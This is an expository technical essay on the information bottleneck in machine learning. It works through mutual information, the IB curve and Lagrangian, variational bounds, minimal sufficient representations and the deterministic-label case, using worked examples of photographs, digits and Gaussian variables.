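# Can the information bottleneck give both extreme compression and high accuracy?

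## What the information bottleneck asks of a representation

The information bottleneck is a method for summarising one variable, X, so that the summary still predicts another, Y. X might be a photograph or a sound recording, and Y might be the name of the person in the photograph or the words in the recording. The method looks for a representation T, computed from X, that carries as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X. It measures both amounts in the same unit, so one can ask how much information about Y, if any, is lost by removing a given amount of information about X.

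In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced the idea with the example of speech. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave, so an engineer who needs only the words can compress a recording well past the point where the sound is lost. Rate–distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, requires a rule set in advance for how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right rule for speech. Tishby and his co-authors derived the rule from a second variable, in this case the transcript. Whatever in the recording helps to predict the transcript is relevant, and the rest can be discarded. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied much the same optimisation in 1975 for a different purpose.

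### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among ten equally likely digits has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

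I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

Mutual information is symmetric, and it equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Relabelling the values of T one-to-one leaves it unchanged, so it does not measure how conveniently the information in T is arranged.

I(X;T) is the *rate*, the information the representation T keeps about the input X, and a lower rate means stronger compression. I(T;Y) is the *retained relevance*. Tishby and colleagues justify using I(X;T) as the rate by counting inputs. There are about 2^H(X) typical inputs, and about 2^H(X|T) of them share a typical value of T. The representation therefore sorts inputs into roughly 2^I(X;T) groups, and naming a group takes I(X;T) bits. The entropy of T would be the wrong measure because T may contain noise. For example, appending a coin toss to T adds one bit to H(T) but doesn't change I(X;T).

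### Why relevance cannot exceed the rate

The encoder p(t|x) produces T from X. It may be random, but it does not use Y, so once X is known, T gives no further information about Y. The three variables therefore form a Markov chain, Y – X – T, for any joint distribution of X and Y.

The chain implies the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). The proof expands the information that T carries about the pair (X, Y) in two orders. Starting with X gives I(X;T) + I(T;Y|X), and the second term is zero because of the chain. Starting with Y gives I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y). The two totals must agree:

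I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. It is the information T keeps about the input beyond what T keeps about the target. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that in medical images this surplus can include how the image was acquired or what a particular patient looks like.

The retained relevance, I(T;Y), has a second upper bound, I(X;Y), because processing X cannot add information about Y that X lacked. The difference, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), is the loss of relevance.

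### A worked example

Suppose a collection holds four kinds of photograph in equal numbers, and a careless annotator mislabels one animal in ten.

| Input x | Probability of x | Probability that the label Y is "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| Cat outdoors | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| Dog indoors | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| Dog outdoors | 1/4 | 0.1 |

The input has an entropy of 2 bits. Half of all labels are "cat", so H(Y) is 1 bit. Given the photograph, the label probabilities are still split 90:10, leaving an entropy of 0.469 bits. The input therefore carries I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, the most that any representation of the input can retain.

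One candidate representation, the *species code*, records "cat" or "dog" and drops the background. It reduces four inputs to two, so its rate is 1 bit. The label still matches the species 90% of the time, so the code retains all 0.531 bits of information about the label. A second candidate, the *blurred code*, records the species but flips it at random one time in ten. Its rate is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The label differs from this code when exactly one of them is wrong about the species, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An 82:18 split has an entropy of 0.680 bits, so the blurred code retains 0.320 bits of information about the label.

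| Representation | Rate (bits) | Retained relevance (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of X | 2 | 0.531 |
| Species code | 1 | 0.531 |
| Blurred code | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Constant (keeps nothing) | 0 | 0 |

A code for the background alone would also have a rate of 1 bit, but no relevance. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) analyses this example with any number of irrelevant bits in the input. Copying d of them into the representation adds exactly d bits to the rate and nothing to the relevance.

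Replacing the full copy with the species code halves the rate without losing any relevance. Replacing the species code with the blurred code saves another 0.469 bits but loses 0.211 bits of relevance. People call both steps "compression", and much of the argument over the bottleneck depends on which one they mean.

### The IB curve and the price of compression

The IB curve gives the best retained relevance available at each rate:

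F(r) = the maximum of I(T;Y) over all encoders with I(X;T) ≤ r.

The curve never falls, and it is concave, so each further bit of rate adds at most as much relevance as the one before. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, stress that it need not be strictly concave and can contain straight segments. In the photograph example, relevance rises from zero to 0.531 bits as the rate rises from zero to 1 bit, then stays flat. The blurred code is on the rising part, and the full copy is on the flat part, where it wastes one bit of rate. For labels with this kind of noise, Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, prove that random flipping attains the best possible trade-off, so no encoder with a rate of 0.531 bits can retain more than 0.320 bits of relevance.

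Maximising under a constraint on the rate is awkward in practice. Most work therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty and maximises the IB Lagrangian,

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T).

The weight on compression, λ, is the minimum relevance that an extra bit of rate must add to be worth keeping. At λ = 0.3, each extra bit must add at least 0.3 bits of relevance. Where the curve is smooth, the maximum is at the point where its slope equals λ.

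Only values of λ between 0 and 1 are of interest. At λ = 0, there is no penalty for copying X in full. At λ = 1 or more, the data processing inequality caps the objective at (1 − λ) I(X;T), which is never above zero, and a constant T already achieves zero. A constant T can also be optimal for some λ below 1. In the example, where one label in ten is wrong, an informative representation beats it only when λ is below 0.64.

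Among the four representations in the table, the species code is best at λ = 0.3. It scores 0.531 − 0.3 = 0.231, against 0.161 for the blurred code, zero for the constant and −0.069 for the full copy. At λ = 0.5 the blurred code overtakes it, 0.054 to 0.031. The two change places at a price of about 0.45. (The table holds only four of the infinitely many possible encoders, so neither winner need be the true maximum.)

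Papers differ in notation, so everything below uses λ. Many authors, including Kolchinsky and colleagues, write β for the λ used above. Others follow the 1999 paper and minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), so that β = 1/λ. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (Park, Fahs and Assaad, 2026) still uses that form, in which the trivial range is β between 0 and 1. A "large β" therefore means strong compression in some papers and weak compression in others. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) has a footnote about this difference. Its β of 0.001 is a β of 1,000 in the other convention.

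### How a neural network approximates the objective

For small tables of probabilities, Tishby and his co-authors derived a condition that any optimal encoder must meet. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[p‖q], which is the average of log(p/q) under p and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The condition is

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] / λ).

The encoder assigns each input mostly to the values of T whose conditional distributions over Y are close to the input's own. Increasing the penalty on retained information makes this assignment less sharp. One can start from a guess and apply the condition repeatedly until the encoder stops changing, but this requires the full joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody has for photographs.

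*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed the bottleneck as a theory of deep neural networks. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so any layer can serve as the representation T. By the data processing inequality, information about Y that one layer loses cannot reappear in a later one. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* (Alomrani, 2021) states this general rule correctly but reverses the inequalities for layers. In the proposed theory, a good network discards irrelevant detail layer by layer. A later, disputed claim is that ordinary training does this by itself, in a distinct compression phase.

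The variational information bottleneck (VIB), from Alemi and colleagues, provided a practical way to train on the objective. Its encoder network turns each input into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and T is a random sample from that distribution. A second network, the decoder, turns T into a predicted distribution q(Y|T). Neither mutual information term is computable in this set-up, so VIB replaces each with a computable bound.

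The bound on relevance uses the cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss of a classifier, which is the average of −log q(Y|T):

cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + average KL[p(Y|T) ‖ q(Y|T)] ≥ H(Y|T).

Retained relevance is therefore at least H(Y) minus the cross-entropy. Equivalently, the relevance lost is at most the cross-entropy minus H(Y|X), the uncertainty that no classifier can remove. The bound is tight exactly when the decoder's predicted probabilities match the true probabilities of Y given T.

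For the rate, VIB compares the encoder's output with a prior r(T), a distribution chosen in advance. Alemi and his co-authors used a standard Gaussian, centred on zero with unit variance:

average KL[p(T|X) ‖ r(T)] = I(X;T) + KL[p(T) ‖ r(T)] ≥ I(X;T).

Here p(T) is the distribution of T across all inputs. The bound is tight exactly when p(T) equals the prior. Training then minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times this divergence. The sum is at least H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T), with equality only if both bounds are tight.

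The slack in the second bound can be large. An encoder that ignores its input and always draws T from a unit-variance Gaussian centred on 3 has a rate of zero but a penalty of 3²/2 = 4.5 nats. Gradient descent would soon remove this slack by moving the centre to zero. The slack is harder to remove when T forms well-separated clusters, one for each class, because that distribution cannot match a single Gaussian, and the penalty includes the mismatch as if it were rate.

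On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alemi and his co-authors reported a test error of 1.13% at λ = 0.001, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. Their best results came when the bound on the rate was between roughly 10 and 100 bits. A mild bottleneck helped, but this was far from extreme compression, since identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.32 bits.

### The critique, and the questions it runs together

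Ideally, a representation would retain all the information X has about Y and nothing else. In the photograph example, that is the species code. Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, call this goal maximum compression and argue that the IB Lagrangian cannot reach it. According to their theorem, retained relevance falls strictly as λ rises, and they conclude that "the prediction performance is unavoidably reduced by the compression". Later work has treated this as settled. *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models* (2025), for instance, describes the standard Lagrangian as a trade-off in which "any compression necessarily degrades predictive performance".

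That last sentence is false if read literally, because dropping the background from the photographs compresses them without degrading anything. The criticism must be about which representation the objective selects, and on that reading it conflates three issues that need different kinds of evidence.

Part of the question is purely mathematical. If the joint distribution is known and every encoder is allowed, is there a positive multiplier at which the species code maximizes the Lagrangian, rather than a slightly blurred version of it? The answer depends on how steeply the IB curve is still rising just before it reaches its maximum, and it differs between deterministic and noisy labels.

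A network may miss the exact optimum because its bounds are slack, its encoder has the wrong form, or gradient descent gets stuck. For noisy labels like those in the example, Tavakoli and Bose prove that an encoder that adds Gaussian noise to the species does strictly worse than one that flips it at random, at every penalty weight where keeping any information is worthwhile. They also trained VIB networks on four image datasets, and the networks collapsed under strong compression. A two-stage method, which learned its features with no penalty and compressed them afterwards, was more accurate at the same penalty weights. So at least some of the lost accuracy seems to come from training rather than from the Lagrangian itself.

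*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that minimising logarithmic loss, which penalises a forecast by −log of the probability it gave to the true label, is equivalent to maximising I(T;Y), while any other loss leads to a different bottleneck with its own curve. Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is one of those other measures. The blurred code retains 40% less relevance than the species code, but its best guess is still right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the species code. A code can also lose information without losing any accuracy. If outdoor cats received the label "cat" only 60% of the time, a code that merged them with indoor cats would lose some information about the label, because it would no longer separate the doubtful cases from the clear ones. The best guess would still be "cat" for both kinds, so accuracy would not change.

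## How much information lossless prediction needs

In the photograph example, the species code loses no relevance at a rate of 1 bit, while the blurred code loses some at 0.531 bits. No code could preserve all the relevance at a rate of, for example, 0.8 bits, and the reason gives a formula for the lowest lossless rate in any prediction problem.

### Sufficient and minimal sufficient representations

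A representation T is *sufficient* when it keeps all the information the input X has about the target Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called a summary of a sample sufficient if it captured all the sample's information about an unknown parameter. For example, if a coin of unknown bias is tossed 100 times, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, because the order of the tosses gives no further evidence about it. The full record takes 100 binary digits, while the number of heads is one of 101 values and carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits.

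The full record is sufficient too, so sufficiency alone doesn't require compression. Lehmann and Scheffé later defined a *minimal* sufficient statistic as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads is minimal because anyone can compute it from any sufficient summary of the tosses. For discrete variables, Shamir and colleagues prove that among the summaries with the highest I(T;Y), those with the lowest I(X;T) are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics. Their rate, I(X;T), is the *lossless floor*.

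### Deriving the floor

The relevance that a representation loses is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, taken over inputs x and the values t they produce:

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = average KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)].

Divergence is never negative, so the loss is zero only if p(y|t) equals p(y|x) for every input x that can produce t. If the loss is zero, two inputs with different label probabilities cannot share a value of T, because p(y|t) cannot equal both.

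Now sort the inputs into groups with identical label probabilities p(y|x), and call the group Z. The photographs form two groups, cats and dogs. In a sufficient representation, each value of T comes from a single group, so T determines Z. For discrete inputs it follows that

I(X;T) ≥ I(Z;T) = H(Z) − H(Z|T) = H(Z).

The inequality holds because Z is a function of X, and the last step holds because T leaves no uncertainty about Z. Setting T equal to the group Z reaches this bound, because Z is sufficient and has a rate of H(Z). The minimum rate for lossless prediction is therefore H(Z), which is 1 bit for the photographs.

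How far is this above I(X;Y), the amount of relevant information there is to keep? Since I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y), the gap is

H(Z) − I(Z;Y) = H(Z|Y),

the uncertainty about the group that remains once the label is known. For the photographs it is 0.469 bits, and it has a plain meaning. Someone who sees both the label and the species code can tell whether the annotator made a mistake. Nobody asked for that information, but every lossless representation has to carry it.

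### Why irrelevant detail is free to discard

Any rate splits into two parts, I(X;T) = I(Z;T) + I(X;T|Z). The term I(Z;T) is information about which group the input belongs to. The term I(X;T|Z) is information that distinguishes inputs within a group, which is useless for prediction because those inputs have identical label probabilities. Armstrong proves that one can remove all of this useless information from any encoder, lossless or not, without changing the encoder's relevance. The proof has three steps and relies on what the paper calls the fibre-average identity, where a fibre is one of these groups.

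1. Within each group z, average the encoder's output probabilities over the inputs: q(t|z) = Σ p(x|z) p(t|x). The new encoder finds the group of its input and draws T from q(t|z).
2. Averaging preserves the joint distribution of T and Z. The label depends on the input only through Z, so the joint distribution of T and Y also stays the same, and I(T;Y) with it.
3. I(Z;T) is the same for both encoders. The new one treats all inputs in a group alike, so its I(X;T|Z) is zero. The rate has therefore fallen by exactly the old encoder's I(X;T|Z).

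An encoder can waste rate on the background without copying it outright. Suppose an encoder always reports the species correctly indoors but gets it wrong for 20% of outdoor photographs, which gives it a rate of 0.639 bits. Averaging its behavior over the photographs of each species produces the blurred code, which errs 10% of the time regardless of background and has a rate of 0.531 bits. Both versions retain 0.320 bits about the label. The 0.108 bits saved were information about the background, because an error by the original encoder meant that the photograph was taken outdoors.

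Averaging raises the IB Lagrangian by λ I(X;T|Z), so at any positive λ, no optimal encoder keeps detail from within a group. The optimality condition from the 1999 paper supports this conclusion, because it depends on the input only through p(y|x). Any loss in prediction must therefore come from compressing the H(Z) bits that separate the groups.

Armstrong also bounds how much irrelevant detail an imperfectly trained network can keep. In the notation used here, an encoder whose score is within δ of the maximum keeps at most δ/λ bits of irrelevant detail. This bound is weak when λ is small. At λ = 0.001, the value at which VIB did best on MNIST, an encoder could score within 0.01 bits of the maximum and still keep 10 bits of irrelevant detail.

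Earlier work contains parts of this identity. Armstrong says Harremoës and Tishby sketched the equality of the two IB curves, for X and for Z, in 2007. Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, proved the averaging identity for finite sets of inputs and labels. The newer proof also covers continuous inputs and adds a result about actual codes. Suppose an encoder may send only one of L messages, and the decoder must turn the message into a forecast scored by logarithmic loss. For a finite set of labels, an encoder given only the group can do as well as one given the whole input, for any L. This is because the expected loss from sending a message depends on the input only through its group, so the encoder can pick the best message for each group.

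### Certain labels and noisy labels

Suppose that every image of a digit has one certain label and that the ten digits are equally common. Thousands of different images of a seven all have the same label probabilities, with all the weight on "7", so they form one group. There are ten groups, and the floor is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which equals both H(Y) and I(X;Y). The label reveals the group completely, so H(Z|Y) is zero and a lossless representation carries no surplus. (The IB curve then has an unusual shape, a straight line up to this point, which causes problems of its own.)

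If the input is a fair bit and its label is flipped 10% of the time, we have the photograph example without the background. The floor is again 1 bit, but I(X;Y) is only 0.531 bits. More noise widens the gap. If 40% of the labels are wrong, I(X;Y) falls to 0.029 bits, but the floor is still 1 bit, about 34 times as much. The two inputs still give different forecasts, 60:40 and 40:60, so a lossless representation must keep them apart even if doing so barely improves prediction. The floor drops to zero only when 50% of the labels are wrong, because the label is then pure noise and both inputs give the same forecast.

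This gap appears when different groups can receive the same label. Random labels alone do not create it. Suppose annotators always identify the species correctly but toss a coin between "cat" and "kitty", and between "dog" and "hound". Someone who has seen the photograph still cannot predict which word the annotator will choose, and H(Y) is 2 bits. Yet I(X;Y) and the floor are both 1 bit, because every label still identifies its group. Xu and Zheng show that merging such interchangeable labels does not change the IB curve.

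### Gaussian variables, where the floor is infinite

Let X and Y be jointly Gaussian, each with unit variance, and let ρ be their correlation. Given X = x, Y is Gaussian with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². Unless ρ is zero, each value of x gives a different mean, so no two inputs can be grouped together. A sufficient representation must therefore determine X exactly, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

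*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) explains why the rate is infinite when f(X) varies continuously. One can divide the range of f(X) into any number n of equally likely cells. Knowing X reveals which cell f(X) falls in, which is log n of information, so the rate has no upper limit. This means the rate can't identify the minimal sufficient statistic. For two independent draws from a Gaussian of unknown mean, the average is minimal and the pair is not, yet both have an infinite rate.

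The floor can be finite even when inputs are continuous. If images are arrays of real numbers but each image determines which of ten labels it has, a representation that outputs the label needs only 3.32 bits. The floor is infinite in the Gaussian case because the forecast varies continuously with the input.

An infinite floor sounds like very bad news for compression, but the full curve shows how little it can matter. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved this case exactly. The best encoder rescales X and adds independent Gaussian noise. With a gain of α and noise of unit variance, T = αX + noise, and the rate is

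r = ½ log₂(1 + α²) bits.

The noise shrinks the squared correlation with Y from ρ² to ρ²α²/(1 + α²), which equals ρ²(1 − 2^(−2r)). A Gaussian pair with squared correlation c shares −½ log₂(1 − c) bits, so the IB curve is

F(r) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ² + ρ² 2^(−2r)).

For ρ² = 0.9, the input carries I(X;Y) = 1.66 bits about the target, and the curve gives these values:

| Rate (bits) | Retained relevance (bits) | Share of I(X;Y) | Loss (bits) |
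|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 1.198 | 72% | 0.463 |
| 3 | 1.566 | 94% | 0.095 |
| 5 | 1.655 | 99.6% | 0.006 |
| Infinite | 1.661 | 100% | 0 |

Beyond about 3 bits, each additional bit of rate cuts the remaining loss to roughly a quarter. The loss never reaches zero at a finite rate, but at 5 bits it would be close enough to zero for almost any purpose.

With several dimensions, Chechik and colleagues find that the encoder works on separate directions in X, the same ones found by canonical correlation analysis (a standard method for finding linear relations between two sets of variables). Direction i has a squared correlation ρᵢ² with the target. The encoder leaves it out until the compression weight λ falls below ρᵢ², and then applies a squared gain of (ρᵢ² − λ)/(λ(1 − ρᵢ²)), with each direction scaled to unit variance. For example, if three directions have squared correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and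 0.1, then at λ = 0.3 the encoder uses 2.20 bits for the first, 0.61 bits for the second and none for the third. Tavakoli and Bose stress that the directions do not depend on λ. A system could learn them once and then adjust only the gains when λ changes.

### Near-lossless compression with discrete inputs

Discrete problems can show the same contrast. Suppose outdoor cats receive the label "cat" 89% of the time instead of 90%, and nothing else changes. There are now three groups, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the floor rises from 1 bit to 1.5 bits. The 1-bit species code is no longer sufficient, but it loses only about 0.0001 bits of relevance.

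Real photographs with noisy labels are presumably like this. Hardly any two would have exactly the same label probabilities, so lossless prediction could need almost as much information as the entropy of the input. A much coarser grouping would lose very little information about the label.

Tavakoli and Bose bound what a coarse grouping can cost. They measure its defect by the relevance it loses when kept in full, ε = I(X;Y|F(X)), where F(X) is the coarse group. For K labels, and with everything in nats, restricting the encoder to F(X) lowers the IB curve at any rate by at most

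τ ln(K − 1) − τ ln τ − (1 − τ) ln(1 − τ), with τ = √(ε/2),

as long as τ is no more than 1 − 1/K. The bound shrinks to zero with ε, so a nearly sufficient grouping is nearly as good at every rate. It is loose, though. In the example with 89% and 90%, it allows a loss of about 0.05 bits, some 500 times what the species code actually loses when kept in full.

### Three meanings of "extreme compression"

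People who ask for extreme compression without loss may have any of three rates in mind, and the answer differs for each.

| Case | I(X;Y) (bits) | Lossless floor (bits) | Most that a rate of I(X;Y) can retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten certain labels | 3.32 | 3.32 | 100% |
| Fair bit, 10% of labels flipped | 0.531 | 1 | 60% |
| Gaussian pair, ρ² = 0.9 | 1.66 | Infinite | 72% |

Compressing down to the floor removes everything irrelevant without making prediction worse. When the floor is finite, the group Z always achieves this. The compression can be extreme by ordinary standards. For example, an image file of a million bits might shrink to 3.32 bits.

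By the data processing inequality, lossless prediction needs a rate of at least I(X;Y), the relevant information available. That rate is sufficient only when the label identifies the group. Compressing the noisy bit to that rate necessarily loses 40% of the relevant information. Pan and colleagues' "maximum compression" keeps everything about the target and nothing else. If "nothing else" is read strictly, this means lossless prediction at a rate of I(X;Y), which is possible when the labels are noise-free. It is impossible for the noisy photographs, because even the species code carries 0.469 bits beyond the relevant information.

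Compressing below both the floor and I(X;Y) loses information about Y under any training objective. At a rate of 1 bit, a representation of the ten digits retains at most 1 of the 3.32 bits of label information. The IB Lagrangian does not cause that loss, or the loss at a rate of I(X;Y) when labels are noisy.

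## When every input has one certain label

When every label is certain, the lossless floor equals I(X;Y), so a representation can keep everything relevant and nothing else. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that maximising the IB Lagrangian produces such a representation for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. They presented this as a difficulty because, by the same argument, maximising the Lagrangian can produce hardly anything else.

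The assumption is that the label is a function of the input, Y = f(X). Most training sets satisfy it even when the underlying task does not. A typical training set contains each image once, with one label, so the image determines the label within that set, even if a second annotator would have disagreed. The assumption fails when a dataset records conflicting labels for the same image, or under label smoothing, a training technique that gives some probability to the wrong classes.

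### The shape of the curve

If X determines Y, then I(X;Y) = H(Y), so the two upper bounds on the retained relevance become I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) and I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y). On a graph of relevance against rate, these bounds are a diagonal line and a horizontal line. They meet at the corner point, where the rate and the relevance both equal H(Y).

A simple encoder shows that the IB curve follows both bounds exactly. With probability α it outputs the correct label f(X), and otherwise it outputs a blank. A blank gives no information about Y, while a label removes all H(Y) of the uncertainty, so the relevance is αH(Y). The encoder's output depends on the input only through the label, which means that T carries no information about X beyond what it carries about Y. The rate is therefore αH(Y) as well. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the encoder up the diagonal from the origin to the corner. Past the corner, extra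 rate cannot help, because no uncertainty about Y remains. The curve is

F(r) = min{r, H(Y)}.

Kolchinsky and his co-authors use zero for the blank, though zero is also one of their labels. Armstrong uses a separate symbol, which makes the arithmetic exact. Armstrong also derives the same curve from the reduction theorem by replacing each input with its label.

Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, list only a handful of cases where the exact curve is known, including the one where every input has one certain label. They prove that computing the curve for an arbitrary table of probabilities is NP-hard, as is computing the maximum of the Lagrangian at any fixed rational λ between 0 and 1. No efficient algorithm can therefore handle every case of either problem unless P = NP. But when every input has one certain label, anyone who knows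 f can write down an optimal encoder for every rate.

### Maximum compression without loss

For any representation T and any λ between 0 and 1, the two bounds give

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T) ≤ (1 − λ) I(T;Y) ≤ (1 − λ) H(Y).

The first step replaces the rate with the relevance, which is never larger than the rate. The second step replaces the relevance with its upper bound. Both steps are equalities when T = Y, so a copy of the label maximises the Lagrangian.

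No other point does as well as the corner when λ is strictly between 0 and 1. Equality in the first step requires the rate to equal the relevance because λ is above 0, and equality in the second requires the relevance to equal H(Y) because λ is below 1. Every maximiser therefore has a rate of exactly H(Y) and loses no information about the target, which makes it a minimal sufficient representation.

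The scores below, in bits, are for ten equally common digits at a weak and a strong penalty.

| Representation | Rate | Relevance | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label plus 10 bits of other detail | 13.32 | 3.32 | 1.99 | −8.67 |
| Label only | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 0.33 |
| Digits merged into five pairs | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bit of information kept about the label adds one bit of relevance and a penalty of λ, so keeping it improves the objective whenever λ is below 1. Any other detail adds only the penalty, so dropping it helps whenever λ is above 0. The label itself is therefore the best representation for every λ between 0 and 1, although its advantage over a constant representation shrinks as λ rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

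When every input has one certain label, the standard objective reaches extreme compression with no loss of prediction. Pan and colleagues' theorem that relevance falls strictly as λ rises cannot hold here. *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (2024) traces the conflict to their proof's use of a derivative that does not exist at the corner point.

The curve can have the same diagonal-then-flat shape even when the labels are not perfectly predictable. According to the 2024 paper, this happens, with I(X;Y) in place of H(Y), whenever some representation has a rate and a relevance both equal to I(X;Y). The labels from annotators who toss a coin between "cat" and "kitty" meet that condition.

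Missing labels give a similar result even though they don't meet the condition. Suppose annotators never confuse cats with dogs but leave a random 10% of photographs unlabelled, and "unlabelled" counts as a value of Y. The relevance is then 0.9 times the information T has about the species, because that information is useful 90% of the time. The curve is a straight line of slope 0.9 up to a rate of 1 bit, then flat. Bruno and Vaccaro include this erasure case in their list. The lossless floor is now 1 bit, which is higher than the 0.9 bits of I(X;Y). Even so, the species code optimizes the Lagrangian with no loss at every λ between 0 and 0.9, because the curve is still rising steeply when it reaches the floor.

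The optimal representation at the corner is simply the correct label, so computing it from an image means solving the whole classification problem. The proof shows that this representation maximizes the objective, but gives no method for finding it.

### Varying λ does not trace the curve

People usually run the bottleneck at many values of λ to see the whole trade-off and choose a point on it. This fails when every input has one certain label, because the curve then has only two slopes, 1 on the diagonal and 0 on the flat part.

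| Compression price | Representations that maximise the Lagrangian |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Every sufficient representation, however large its rate |
| 0 < λ < 1 | Only those at the corner point |
| λ = 1 | Every point on the diagonal, from the constant to the label |
| λ > 1 | Only those with a rate of zero |

Suppose an engineer has a channel that carries 2 bits per image and wants the best 2-bit summary of a digit. No value of λ singles out that summary, because at λ = 1 it ties with every other summary on the diagonal, and at any other λ a different summary scores better. Anyone who uses the bottleneck for clustering and wants to control the number of clusters has the same problem.

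Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary classifier training, which minimises cross-entropy with no penalty on the rate. All sufficient representations are equally good under that objective, so it gives no reason to expect compression. If ordinary training does compress, the cause must be something else, such as the way gradient descent moves through the possible solutions.

### Optimal representations need not be useful

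The encoder that sometimes outputs a blank is optimal at every rate up to H(Y), but it compresses by dropping the label at random, which reveals nothing about the structure of the inputs. Kolchinsky and his co-authors contrast it with a more useful compressed representation of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. That representation might merge border collies with golden retrievers, because they look alike, and keep teapots separate.

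Such a merger is on the IB curve, but so is every other grouping of the labels. A grouping is a function of the label, so its rate and relevance both equal its entropy. If the classes are equally common, merging border collies with teapots gives the same rate and relevance as merging them with golden retrievers, because mutual information depends only on probabilities and not on how similar the classes are.

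Two ways of compressing ten equally common digits can each have a rate of about 1 bit and retain about 1 bit of information on the label, but differ in accuracy. If the digits are divided into two groups of five and only the group is kept, the best guess is right 20% of the time. If the label is copied 30% of the time and otherwise left blank, the best guess is right about 37% of the time.

Changing how the objective measures compression removes only some of these solutions. In the *deterministic information bottleneck*, DJ Strouse and David Schwab replaced the rate with H(T), the entropy of the representation. The encoder that randomly outputs blanks is then no longer optimal, because the blanks add to H(T). Kolchinsky and his co-authors show that every grouping of the labels remains optimal, including those that make no sense to a person. They also show that a copy of the label still maximises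 the new Lagrangian for every weight on H(T) between 0 and 1.

### Layers of an accurate network

According to Kolchinsky and his co-authors, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested in 2017 that the layers of a trained network lie at different points of the trade-off. Later layers would compress the input more than early layers but keep less information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby demonstrated this on an artificial task with noisy labels.

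This pattern is impossible in a network that classifies every example correctly. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain the label can be, given a representation from which one can guess it with error probability e. For K classes,

H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the last layer retains all H(Y) of the label information. Earlier layers must retain at least as much, by the data processing inequality, and they cannot retain more than H(Y). All the layers therefore have the same relevance. Their rates can still differ, because a later layer may have discarded detail that an earlier one kept. On the graph, every layer lies on the flat part of the curve or at the corner.

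A small error rate leaves a little room for a trade-off. With ten equally common classes and 1% of examples misclassified, the last layer lacks at most 0.11 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the label, so an earlier layer can carry at most 0.11 bits more information about the label than the last layer does.

These results apply to whichever data one uses to measure the information. Deep networks often reach zero error on their training sets, in which case the argument covers the training data, but it covers test data only if the network makes no mistakes there either. In networks with skip connections, one has to choose groups of neurons that together carry everything passing from the input to the output. The argument concerns only what could be lost through compression, not whether training makes later layers compress.

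### Nearly certain labels

Real labels contain mistakes, so a result that needed perfect certainty would matter little. Kolchinsky and his co-authors therefore measure how far a joint distribution of X and Y is from one with certain labels and the same inputs. Their distance ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the share of labels that disagree with f(X). For K classes and ε up to 1/2, they define

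γ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log K

and prove that any maximiser of the Lagrangian has

- a retained relevance between H(Y) − γ/(1 − λ) and H(Y), and
- a rate between H(Y) − γ/(1 − λ) and H(Y) + γ/λ.

As ε shrinks, γ shrinks in proportion to −ε log ε, and the solutions for any fixed λ approach the corner. Only a λ very near 0 or 1 would give a substantially different solution.

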